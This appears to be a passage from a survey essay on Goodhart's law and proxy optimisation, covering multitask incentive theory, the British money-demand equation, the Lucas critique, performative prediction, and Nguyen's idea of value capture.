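Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. *Minimal Balance* requires every feasible state that maximises the true value to have at least one omitted feature above its floor. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy takes all the omitted features to their floors, so it cannot lead to the best state when Minimal Balance holds. The example meets this condition because its best state has 3.32 units of beauty.

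To support Minimal Balance, Neth imagines the features as people bargaining over a fixed budget. Optimising the proxy would give the best deal for the people present, who stand for the features it measures. Minimal Balance requires only that a fair deal for everyone would give something to at least one of the absent people, who stand for the features it omits.

Almost every real policy misses the best possible state, so doing so is a mild failure. The more demanding condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted feature is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy then makes things worse than doing nothing. States without beauty are worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails from (2, 2), which is worth 4.

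Both conditions avoid the trouble with scales. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank.

Neth also suggests measuring the damage in two ways. The loss compared with the best feasible state is about 2.4 in the example, wherever the world starts. Learning the true value well enough to maximise it would be worthwhile if doing so used up less value than that. The loss compared with the starting point is 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, if it starts at (2, 2).

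The theorem implies that the omitted feature falls to its minimum, and if Actual Balance holds, every such state is worse than the present one. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether Actual Balance is true of a particular case. Neth thinks it often is, because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and there is usually some reason for the way things are. He mentions Chesterton's Fence, the principle that nobody should take down a fence before finding out why it is there.

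His example is a philosophy department that maximises its number of publications. At first this helps, but then its members flood the journals with variations of the same paper. If the department already does significant work, it has a good deal to lose. A department that hardly publishes anything is more like the state (2, 2), and might gain from even a crude target.

Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run and, without further assumptions, do not show how soon the harm begins. A school authority could pursue test scores for decades without coming near the extreme state in the theorem.

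The main model also has no uncertainty. Neth sketches an extension in which each feature stands for an expected value, but this extension cannot represent someone who cares how the features vary together. Nothing in the model reacts strategically, and only the optimiser changes the world, whereas in practice a drop in beauty might have an unrelated cause. Even so, Neth thinks the argument is strong enough to create a dilemma for anyone who applies decision theory to real choices.

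### Paying people for part of the job

Managers had noticed the problem long before anyone applied it to robots. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 management article, observes that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Kerr encouraged organisations to reward the behaviour they want, which is hard to do when nobody can measure that behaviour.

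Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do in that case. They began with the puzzle of why employers tie pay to performance far less often than standard economic theory predicted. They also had in mind the debate over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage, because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills in order to teach the basic skills in the tests.

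In the relevant version of the model, a worker divides her time among several tasks, all of which take the same effort per hour. Unlike in most earlier models, she enjoys her work up to a point, so she works a certain number of hours without any bonus. Because she doesn't mind how she divides those hours, she is willing to divide them as her employer asks.

Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week on a flat wage. Spending b hours on basic skills and c hours on reasoning is worth √b + √c to her pupils, so each subject has diminishing returns. The tests measure only the √b term. The school then offers a bonus for test results, large enough to make her work 50 hours.

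| Pay | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Value the tests measure | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Bonus for test results | 50 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The teacher spends all 50 hours on basic skills, because an hour on reasoning is just as tiring and earns no bonus. The measured result rises by 58% but the total falls by 21%, even before counting the cost of the bonus or the strain of her longer week. She would have to work more than 80 hours for her pupils to be better off than under the flat wage. A smaller bonus wouldn't solve the problem, because any bonus makes her prefer an hour on basic skills to an hour on reasoning.

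Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured part. For these jobs, a flat wage is better than any bonus for the measured part, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. This could explain why such contracts rarely reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that another explanation could be that owners often change the design partway through, which would void any deadline.

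The evidence they cite from other researchers fits the theory but doesn't test it directly. Electronic components companies use their own sales staff in some districts and independent agents in others. The best predictor of an employed sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. Fast-food chains show a similar contrast. Around 1990, a franchisee of a chain such as McDonald's or Burger King kept at least 90% of sales, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant usually received no explicit incentive pay.

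Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchisee, unlike a manager paid for this month's sales, also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to look after it. But these comparisons include no data on how staff spent their time, so they can't show that a bonus would have drawn effort away from the unmeasured work.

### What the unpaid hours depend on

The flat wage does well in the worked case because the teacher willingly works 40 hours and divides them as the school asks. If she preferred to spend them all on basic skills, the flat wage would protect reasoning no better than the bonus. So how much an omitted feature is neglected depends partly on what people do without extra pay.

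Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. They argue that many organisations have to serve contradictory goals, which no reward system can make consistent. A police force's official goal may be to fight crime, but it may also need its officers to do a kind of social work. If it rewarded only work towards the official goal, both the force and the public would suffer. Boettger and Greer say that Kerr wanted an organisation in which "no one needs goodness", whereas they would train people to handle conflicting demands.

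Their police example also supports the scarcity argument, because the official goal is itself an incomplete proxy for what the public needs. They disagree with Kerr about whether to rely on the rewards or on the people. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) makes the related complaint that research after Kerr increasingly reduced reward systems to incentive pay and neglected the other ways companies influence behaviour.

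The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model provides no such unpaid help. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract, since both require people to turn their intentions into something that can guide behaviour. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an employee has interests of her own, which may conflict with her employer's, whereas an AI agent has only the objective that its designers programmed. A conflict can still arise because the designers cannot specify that objective completely. An employee may fill a gap in her contract out of habit or pride in her work, but the robot's designers would have to include that inclination in its objective.

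### When the omitted features survive

Step 2 of the proof assumes that giving up some of an omitted feature frees resources for a measured one, which isn't always true. Suppose a pupil's score on a reading test, x, cannot be more than twice the amount she reads for pleasure, y, and that the two share a budget of x + y ≤ 6. The highest possible score is then 4, which requires 2 units of reading for pleasure. A school that cared only about the test would still protect the reading, because cutting it would lower the score. With a score of 4, the true value, x + y, is also as high as the budget allows.

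Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has a formula for cases between this one and the teacher with the bonus. If we set aside risk and errors in measurement, and the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus for the measured task is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the worker's cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much work on the unmeasured task raises the worker's cost of doing more of that task. Each extra unit of measured work therefore displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured work.

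If measured and unmeasured work are each worth 1 per unit and neither affects the other, the bonus should be 1. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the bonus should be 0.5. If it instead adds half a unit, perhaps because pupils who know the basics are easier to teach reasoning, the bonus should be 1.5, and the school should pay more for test results than they are worth in themselves. If half a unit is displaced and unmeasured work is worth 3 per unit, the formula gives −0.5, and the school would do best to discourage work on the tests.

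So an employer who knows that her measure is incomplete still needs to know whether the measured work displaces the rest or supports it before she decides whether to reward it. The answer could change as the pressure rises. A school that begins to drill its pupils in basic arithmetic may well make them better at reasoning, but by the third hour of practice tests each day, the drilling probably takes time from everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for an efficient robot, one that gives up an omitted feature only to gain more of a measured one. If the proxy contains the features that initially do the most good for the resources they use, small increases in the proxy are sure to raise the true value. The guarantee covers only states near the starting point, so they propose that people revise the proxy as they go.

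Sometimes omitted features fall to their minimum without causing harm. In Neth's example, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of resources adds twice as much value when spent on y as when spent on x, so spending everything on y maximises both the proxy and the true value.

A higher floor can also limit the damage. If beauty could not fall below 2 in Neth's main example, the optimiser would stop at (4, 2), with a true value of 6 instead of 4.25. An inspector who enforces a minimum standard only needs to recognise when a feature has dropped below it, which is often easier than measuring the feature precisely enough to reward it.

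Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. If one teacher taught only basic skills and another taught only reasoning, a bonus for the first could not reduce the time spent teaching reasoning. In their model of two workers, when one is to work more than the other, the best arrangement gives her all the tasks that are easiest to measure, along with stronger incentives, and gives her colleague the tasks that are hardest to measure. They note that an employer can't always separate tasks like this. For example, the same factory worker controls both how quickly a part is made and how well.

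## The economists' view that regularities fail once policy relies on them

A bonus for test results doesn't reward reasoning that the tests never covered, and a careful observer could have spotted this gap beforehand. Economists have worried more about models that are accurate until somebody uses them. A government notices a regularity in people's behaviour and bases a policy on it, but the policy then gives people reasons to behave differently. Past data can't reveal this error, which arises only once the policy is in place.

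### The British money equation

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. He recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that he was effectively the only person there with a good knowledge of recent monetary theory. The International Monetary Fund, which was lending to Britain, wanted limits on credit. It calculated them from a *demand-for-money equation*, which predicts how much money households and firms will hold, given their incomes, prices and interest rates. A central bank that trusts the equation can treat growth in the money stock as a guide to spending and restrain that growth by raising interest rates.

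The Bank asked Goodhart to find out whether the British equation was reliable. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money* (1970), explained that if other financial assets were poor substitutes for money, to a degree that varied, changes in the money supply would have powerful but erratic effects. When estimated, the equation looked stable both for M1, which is roughly cash and current accounts, and for M3, which also includes deposits that earn interest. The Bank made M3 its main measure of monetary conditions.

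The government still limited bank lending directly, as it had almost continuously since 1939. The large banks also had a cartel, all paying depositors 2 percentage points less than the Bank's own rate. The Bank wanted to abolish the limits and used Goodhart's work as one of its arguments, since a stable equation meant that interest rates alone could restrain lending. The Treasury feared an explosion of credit but gave way. The lending limits and the cartel both ended in September 1971.

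The banks immediately began competing for large deposits. Between then and the end of 1972, the value of certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for money placed with a bank) held outside the banks rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million. At times banks paid more for deposits than they charged their best customers for overdrafts, so some companies borrowed money just to deposit it.

In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche fitted money-demand equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. Over those ten quarters, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%, while companies' holdings of M3 roughly doubled. The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them it missed by more than twice its standard error. The M1 equation missed by that much in only two. Interest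 rates reached 13% in the autumn of 1973. The government still wanted slower monetary growth but did not want rates to rise further, so in December the Bank introduced a new direct control that penalised growth in interest-bearing deposits.

Goodhart described these events at a conference in Sydney in 1975. In his paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), he calls the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy" and states his law, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short account of the law's origins, he says he meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

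Goodhart had observed that money equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the failure was nearly always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen. Central banks had tended to choose the measure with the most stable record, so they should have expected it to be somewhat less stable afterwards, just as the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. But that effect would only bring the chosen measure back towards the others, and wouldn't explain Goodhart's finding that it did worse than them.

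In Britain, the reform itself put pressure on the regularity. Companies that borrowed money to redeposit it wanted a profit and weren't trying to mislead the Bank. Some critics blamed the Bank for creating too much money, but Hacche replied that an excess should have shown up in M1 too. He also noted that money had behaved similarly in Canada after a similar reform in 1967. He thought the equation had failed because interest on large deposits now mattered. Adding that interest rate improved the results, but the other coefficients shifted enough to suggest that it wasn't the whole explanation.

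The demand for money may have been steadier than the original equation made it appear. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, fitted an equation for M3 that allowed for the interest on new kinds of bank account, and found no sign that the 1971 reform had made demand unstable. The original equation had left out the rate on deposits, which did little harm while the cartel tied that rate to the Bank's own. M3 also remained of some use. It surged and later slowed ahead of inflation, which convinced most British monetarists that it was the measure to watch.

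### Lucas's argument

The American economist Robert Lucas turned the problem into a general theory in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments were using large statistical models to compare policies. Lucas objected that the coefficients in these models depend partly on people's expectations, which depend on the policy in force. So the coefficients will change when the policy does.

Suppose firms produce 1% more than normal for every point by which inflation exceeds what they expected, because they mistake part of a general rise in prices for demand for their own goods. Inflation has averaged 2% for years, with random ups and downs, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who studies those years will find that

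output above normal (%) = inflation (%) − 2.

The equation fits perfectly. A government that trusts it might choose 6% inflation, hoping for 4% more output every year.

| Situation | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output predicted by the equation | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year under the old policy | 2% | 2% | normal | normal |
| First year of the new policy | 6% | 2% | 4% above normal | 4% above normal |
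| Once people expect the new policy | 6% | 6% | 4% above normal | normal |
| First year after a return to 2% | 2% | 6% | normal | 4% below normal |

The firms respond to surprises in the same way throughout. But the 2 in the equation was their expectation, which depended on the old policy.

The effect of each point of surprise inflation can change as well. Suppose half the variation in the price of bread comes from general inflation and half from demand for bread. A baker who sees an unexpected rise in her price will treat half of it as real demand. If the government makes inflation more erratic, so that inflation causes three-quarters of the variation, she will treat only a quarter of the rise as real. Each point of surprise inflation then produces half as much extra bread as before.

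Lucas's remedy was to model things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out from them how people would behave under each policy. His argument doesn't establish how much or how quickly behaviour will change. The old equation is right in the first year of the new policy, and if people learn slowly it might be nearly right for several years. Goodhart accepts that people don't make the same systematic error for ever, but finds it ridiculous to assume that everyone knows the true model of the economy, which the economist building the replacement model doesn't know either.

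### Campbell's law

Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument but is rather more general. Authorities that set a target want to show they have met it, and may ignore signs that people are manipulating the result.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, from the mid-1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out what is now called Campbell's law. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Campbell wrote, for example, that the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, because the police left some offences unrecorded and downgraded others.

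In the inflation example, the government measures inflation and output correctly, and only the link between them changes. The police in Campbell's example make the record false by recording burglaries as petty thefts. An independent audit could catch this, but it would find nothing wrong with the inflation figures. The second half of Campbell's law, about distorting the process, is closer to the case of the teacher who stops teaching reasoning to drill basic skills.

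The British money figures were somewhere in between. They correctly recorded real deposits, but when a company borrowed money and deposited it to profit from the difference in interest rates, the deposit was weak evidence of what the company planned to spend.

### People who adjust to a published formula

Nearly fifty years after the Sydney conference, Goodhart co-wrote a formal model of his law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In the model, a statistician fits a formula to honest past data and publishes the formula. The people it will score next want high scores and can alter their data at a cost.

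Suppose a lender's formula gives 2 points for every unit of reported savings, and overstating savings by a units is as bad for an applicant as losing 2a² points. The applicant chooses a to maximise 2a − 2a², so she overstates by half a unit, which gains her 1 point and is as bad for her as losing 0.5. Everyone else does the same, so the lender's predictions are all 1 point too high.

If the lender knows the cost, it can subtract 1 point from every score, and its predictions are again as good as they were on honest data. But the applicants keep overstating, because anyone who stopped would lose a point, so each bears a cost of 0.5 and gains nothing.

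A flat deduction doesn't work if the cost depends on the percentage by which people overstate, because people with larger savings then overstate by more. The lender must instead give fewer points per unit, about 1.46 rather than 2 with a similar cost formula. Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure that puts Lucas's remedy into practice. For each candidate formula, the statistician works out how people would respond, alters the past data accordingly, and checks how well the formula predicts.

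Shrinking the coefficients, which statisticians already do to avoid fitting noise, also reduces the reward for manipulation. But a lender who cares only about accuracy will shrink them less than is best for society, since the applicants bear the cost of the manipulation. Averaging several formulas can also reduce that cost. If one formula gives 2 points per unit of savings and another gives 2 per unit of an unrelated quantity that is equally costly to fake, their average gives 1 point for each, and the total cost of manipulation falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

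If the lender in this example had only wanted to rank applicants, it could have ignored the problem, because everyone's score rose by the same amount. The problem is harder when manipulation costs some people less than others. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that these costs are known and the same for everyone, but they cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between people make the bias impossible to eliminate.

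### Predictions that change the outcome

A loan applicant who overstates her savings doesn't change whether she will repay the loan. But some predictions affect the outcome they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow's house-price estimates, which directly affect sale prices.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced *performative prediction*, a general framework for such cases. D(θ) denotes the data that the world produces while a model with parameters θ is in use. An ordinary test measures the model's error on old data. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on D(θ), the data that its own use helps to produce. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains performative risk for a wider readership.

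Traffic forecasts are a simple case. Suppose a road has a delay of 60 minutes when nobody hears a forecast, and each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the real delay by half a minute. A forecaster relying on past data predicts 60 minutes, and the delay is 30. She predicts 30 the next day, and it is 45. If she keeps predicting the previous day's delay, her forecast settles at 40, which is correct because a 40-minute forecast cuts the delay by 20 minutes, from 60 to 40.

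If drivers react three times as strongly, a forecast of 60 minutes empties the road, so the next forecast is zero and the jam returns. The forecasts alternate between 60 minutes and zero forever, although a forecast of 24 minutes would have been right. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, for suitable measures of error, repeated retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

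Economists had argued about this long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes how Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, concluded that an authoritative economic forecast would necessarily invalidate itself. In the 1950s, other scholars replied that a correct forecast can exist even when people react to it, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find correct predictions efficiently, at least if "correct" means matching outcomes on average. But it notes that such predictions aren't always desirable. If a respected analyst predicts that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, even if it would have survived a more optimistic forecast.

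A regularity doesn't have to fail when people rely on it, and may even become stronger. A prediction can also fail for a good reason, such as when a doctor predicts an illness in time to prevent it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore rejects the idea that performative prediction is just Goodhart's law under another name.

### Does the law apply to a thermostat?

The writer Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects to the popular saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, yet temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections remains a good measure of progress against the disease, and most central banks now target inflation itself. Davies thinks the law is about proxies for hidden states of complex systems. M3 was such a proxy, although he names a narrower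 measure, M0, as the one that failed. He advises targeting what you care about, even if something related is easier to measure. The economist Scott Sumner, in *Goodhart’s Law and NGDP targeting*, also takes the law to be about intermediate targets.

The thermostat, which Milton Friedman used to explain monetary policy, supports Davies in another way. In a house without one, burning more gas makes the rooms warmer. With a good thermostat, gas use rises and falls with the weather while the rooms stay at 20 degrees, so the records show no link between gas and warmth. A statistical regularity has collapsed because someone used it for control, as Goodhart's wording predicts, but the house is comfortable and the thermometer is still accurate.

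But the thermostat is also an easy case, because the air in the room doesn't try to manipulate the sensor's reading. A tenant who wants more heat but isn't allowed to change the setting can hold a bag of ice against the sensor, which is the problem Campbell described. Even without tampering, the bedrooms may be cold if the sensor is in a warm hallway.

Davies repeats his argument in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, where he says that nobody can game a direct measure of an input or an output. One of his readers objected that officials can count only the smallpox cases that someone detects and reports, and could lower that number by testing less or by threatening the people who report. In the last years of the eradication campaign, health authorities offered rewards for reporting cases, which gave people a reason to find more. Smallpox cases resemble the thermostat only with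 arrangements like these in place.

Inflation is fairly similar to the thermostat case, provided that the central bank doesn't compile the figures. Expectations can even help, because firms that trust a 2% target will tend to set their prices accordingly. But a central bank can't set inflation directly. It relies on estimated links between interest rates, spending and prices, and Lucas's argument applies to all of them. Davies's advice therefore removes the weak link between the target and the goal, but leaves those between the bank's instruments and the target.

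Test scores are much less like the thermostat. Davies would call teaching to the test "not testing for the outcomes you want", but another reader replied that nobody can test for everything we want from education. A school authority can't follow the advice to target the outcomes it wants if it can't measure them.

Davies would prefer managers to agree on an output and a budget with the people doing the work, and then leave them alone. He admits that hardly anyone has subordinates they can trust that completely. For everyone else, he recommends using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and treating a bad number as a reason to investigate rather than to punish.

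## The view that a score can replace the value it stood for

A manager who follows Davies's advice and investigates a bad number must still remember what the number was for. Nearly everyone in the earlier cases remembered this. The lender still wanted accurate predictions after applicants began to overstate their savings, and the Bank of England still wanted to restrain lending after its equation failed. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about people who start using a score as a guide to something they value and end up valuing the score instead.

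### How value capture works

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two old friends. She had looked forward to operas and leisurely dinners, but her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps were the only one of the three with a running total.

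He calls this *value capture* and gives three conditions for it:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with a simplified and usually numerical version of those values.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of their life.

The third condition excludes a lot of ordinary behaviour. Someone who wants to feel better in her body might aim to walk more steps for a few months, then ask whether she feels better and drop the target if she doesn't. Nguyen regards this as controlled use of a proxy, because she still judges the target by her richer idea of health. An aspiring immigration lawyer can also study law-school rankings without being captured, if she wants the influence that a high-ranked school would bring but would still choose a somewhat lower-ranked school that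 teaches activism.

Value capture also differs from gaming. A police officer who records a burglary as a petty theft knows the record is false and exploits the difference between it and the facts. A captured person no longer pays attention to that difference. If people stopped rewarding the number, the officer would have no reason to falsify it, but a captured person might keep pursuing it.

Nguyen's closest example comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it also published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. But prestige is also a reward, and a minister who wants a good headline may still know what the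 index leaves out.

### Why the loss is hard to notice

Someone can find the error in a proxy only by comparing it with the goal, and a captured person no longer does. Sometimes the change is open, as when a person who took a job for the joy of it now says she cares only about the money. Nguyen suspects that people just as often keep describing their values in the old way and change only how they apply them. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth and understanding. But if he judges each paper by its citations and writes more papers like the successful ones, in practice he is pursuing citations, and asking him about his values would not reveal this.

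Nguyen has described something similar in his own career. According to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his 2026 book of the same name, nobody told him to care about the rankings of philosophy journals. But everyone around him talked in terms of rankings, and he came to assume that success meant publishing in higher-ranked journals. He eventually grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left philosophy.

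Nguyen noticed the problem because he was bored, but not everyone gets such a warning. He notes that a captured person can be energetic and wholehearted, like a capitalist entirely devoted to money. Scores are also attractive in ways that make people less likely to question them. People tend to believe what is easy to take in, as numbers are. You can see at once from a score how well you are doing, and you can use it to justify yourself to a stranger, which is hard to do with a love of some obscure old comedy.

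### What Nguyen thinks is lost

Nguyen argues that captured values fit people badly. He tried to build an earlier version of his paper on the idea that a captured person's values aren't really her own, but decided that the argument didn't work. People get many of their values from family and culture anyway, and they often choose their Fitbits freely. He is still undecided about autonomy.

Nguyen relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people find goals that suit them. They try a goal, live with it for a while, notice whether they are absorbed or bored, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of working up the scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and to do them with as much control as he could, and he came home from trips feeling restored. A Fitbit user has no say in how the device counts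 steps, so she can accept or reject the score but can't adjust it in this way.

Nguyen doubts that better scores would solve the problem, because large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide in a fertile valley was therefore smaller than one on poor ground, and only people with local knowledge could say how big it was. Because an acre is the same size everywhere, a distant official can add up acres without local knowledge, but for the same reason he can't work out from the total how many families the land will feed.

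This argument is weaker for people whom the standard measure happens to suit. Nguyen himself says that some climbers flourish by working up the difficulty scale. If they enjoy it, Millgram's method gives them no reason to change. They might have found something better by exploring, but that would be hard to show for any particular climber.

Adjusting a goal can also be an excuse. Someone who decides after two weeks that fitness, for her, doesn't involve much exercise may have learned something about herself, or she may just not feel like exercising. If she bought the Fitbit because she knew she would be tempted to stop, she may be better off with a target she can't reinterpret.

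### Law schools under a published ranking

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. The American magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking law schools annually in 1990, and soon covered every accredited school in the country. For *Fear of Falling* (2007), Sauder and Espeland conducted 140 interviews with administrators, teachers and other staff, averaging 45 minutes, and 93 brief interviews with prospective students. They also visited seven schools and analysed admissions figures.

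The administrators consistently said that schools spent more on marketing, to improve their reputation scores in the magazine's survey, and more on merit scholarships, to attract students with better grades and test results. Some administrators doubted that this was a good use of the money. Some schools also gamed the figures. Espeland and Sauder's later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, drew on more than 200 interviews. According to an account of the book on the news site Higher Ed Dive, law schools put scores on the LSAT admissions test above everything else in an application. The scores counted for 12.5% of a school's rank, and the emphasis on them reduced the number of black and Latino students. Nguyen adds that most schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poorer local communities, because a school that kept one fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants.

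Much of this is compliance. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) reports that most educators criticise the methods behind university rankings and very much resent their influence, but can't risk ignoring them. People who resent a score haven't adopted it as their own value. Nguyen accepts that the administrators may simply have faced perverse incentives, but he thinks the rankings captured the students' values. He says that choosing a law school used to make many students ask what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After the rankings appeared, most seemed to want the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one.

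The evidence about students is harder to interpret. Sauder and Espeland's statistical analysis found that a school's rank affects how many people apply, how many of the strongest candidates apply, and how many accept a place. But a student who wants a good job and knows that employers look at the rankings would behave much like one who values a high rank for its own sake. Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* analyses the rankings as a signal, and reading a signal sensibly is a controlled use of a proxy. Nguyen relies on what Espeland and Sauder found in students' online discussions, which may reveal more about motives, but we would want similar records from before 1990 to show that students' values had changed.

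Sauder and Espeland also conducted 30 interviews with business-school administrators. Deans described many of the same pressures that law schools faced, but said that having several business-school rankings made small changes in any one of them matter less, gave schools more control over their reputations and made outsiders somewhat more sceptical. It is presumably harder to mistake a ranking for the value of an education when other rankings differ from it.

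### Counting steps and pages

Experiments can test more directly whether a number changes how people feel about an activity. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) reports six, all using activities that people often do for pleasure. Some participants could see a count of how much they had done, and others couldn't. No one earned anything extra for doing more. Participants then rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7.

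| Activity | Participants | Enjoyment without a count | Enjoyment with a count | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring shapes | 105 | 5.13 | 4.63 | 0.062 |
| Walking, pedometer offered | 95 | 5.33 | 4.82 | 0.030 |
| Walking, told to check the pedometer | 100 | 5.21 | 4.47 | 0.001 |
| Reading, no reason given | 310 | 5.97 | 5.19 | 0.003 |
| Reading, with or without a memory task | 236 | 5.64 | 5.27 | 0.057 |
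| Reading, free to check the count | 66 | 5.37 | 4.68 | 0.020 |

The number of participants is for the whole experiment, although two rows compare only some of its groups. Participants who could see a count usually did more. In the colouring experiment, they finished 8.7 shapes in ten minutes instead of 6.9, but they used fewer colours, and independent judges rated their pictures less creative. The measured quantity rose while enjoyment fell, which is reversal if enjoyment was the goal. The drops in enjoyment are modest, roughly 0.4 to 0.8 of a point, and two miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but all six are in the same direction.

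Etkin's average step counts for the first walking experiment, converted from a logarithmic scale, are about 2,900 for people who could see their pedometers and 1,100 for people whose pedometers were taped shut. That is a surprisingly large effect for simply being able to see the count. Some of the counts may have been wrong, although that wouldn't explain the difference in enjoyment.

All but four of the people offered a pedometer in that experiment took one, and those who did enjoyed walking less than the control group, even though they had chosen to count their steps. They had also walked further, but that doesn't explain the difference, because enjoyment was unrelated to the number of steps. In the next experiment, people who could see their steps were more likely to describe walking as work, which Etkin thinks explains the effect. So the mechanism differs from the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's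 model, in which a neglected feature declines because the optimiser takes resources from it. Here, drawing attention to the number seems to have been enough to reduce enjoyment.

Reading experiments support this explanation. When Etkin described reading as useful and educational, the page count no longer reduced enjoyment. In another experiment, she removed the count for the last two minutes, and people who had seen it earlier read 3.75 pages on average, compared with 4.20 for the others. In the last experiment, 27.3% of those who had been able to check the count chose to keep reading, compared with 48.5% of the control group. Etkin reports a p-value of 0.041, but the percentages correspond to 9 and 16 people out of 33, for which the standard chi-squared test gives about 0.08.

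People don't seem to expect this. When Etkin asked a separate group of 104 people, 88% wanted to have their steps counted, and on average they predicted that counting would make walking more enjoyable. That fits Nguyen's claim that the loss is hard to notice. But the experiments lasted between a few minutes and a day, and measured enjoyment rather than values. The participants who read less after the count was gone may have done so because they had started reading for the number, or because they were bored.

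### The dispute over goal-setting

Managers usually set a target as well as measuring performance, whereas a step counter only reports a number. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) accepts that hundreds of experiments have found that specific, challenging goals improve performance more than telling people to do their best. But it argues that managers set such goals too freely and overlook the side effects, which include cheating, neglect of everything outside the goal and less interest in the work itself. In the early 1990s, for example, the retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and carried out unnecessary repairs.

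The Sears case looks like gaming, since a mechanic can usually tell when a car doesn't need the repair he is selling. An experiment by Staw and Boettger, cited by Ordóñez and colleagues, is a little closer to value capture. Students proofread a paragraph for a brochure that contained both grammatical errors and blatant errors of content. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told specifically to correct grammar or to correct content. The narrow goal seems to have made students forget what the brochure was for, although some may have noticed the other errors and just followed instructions.

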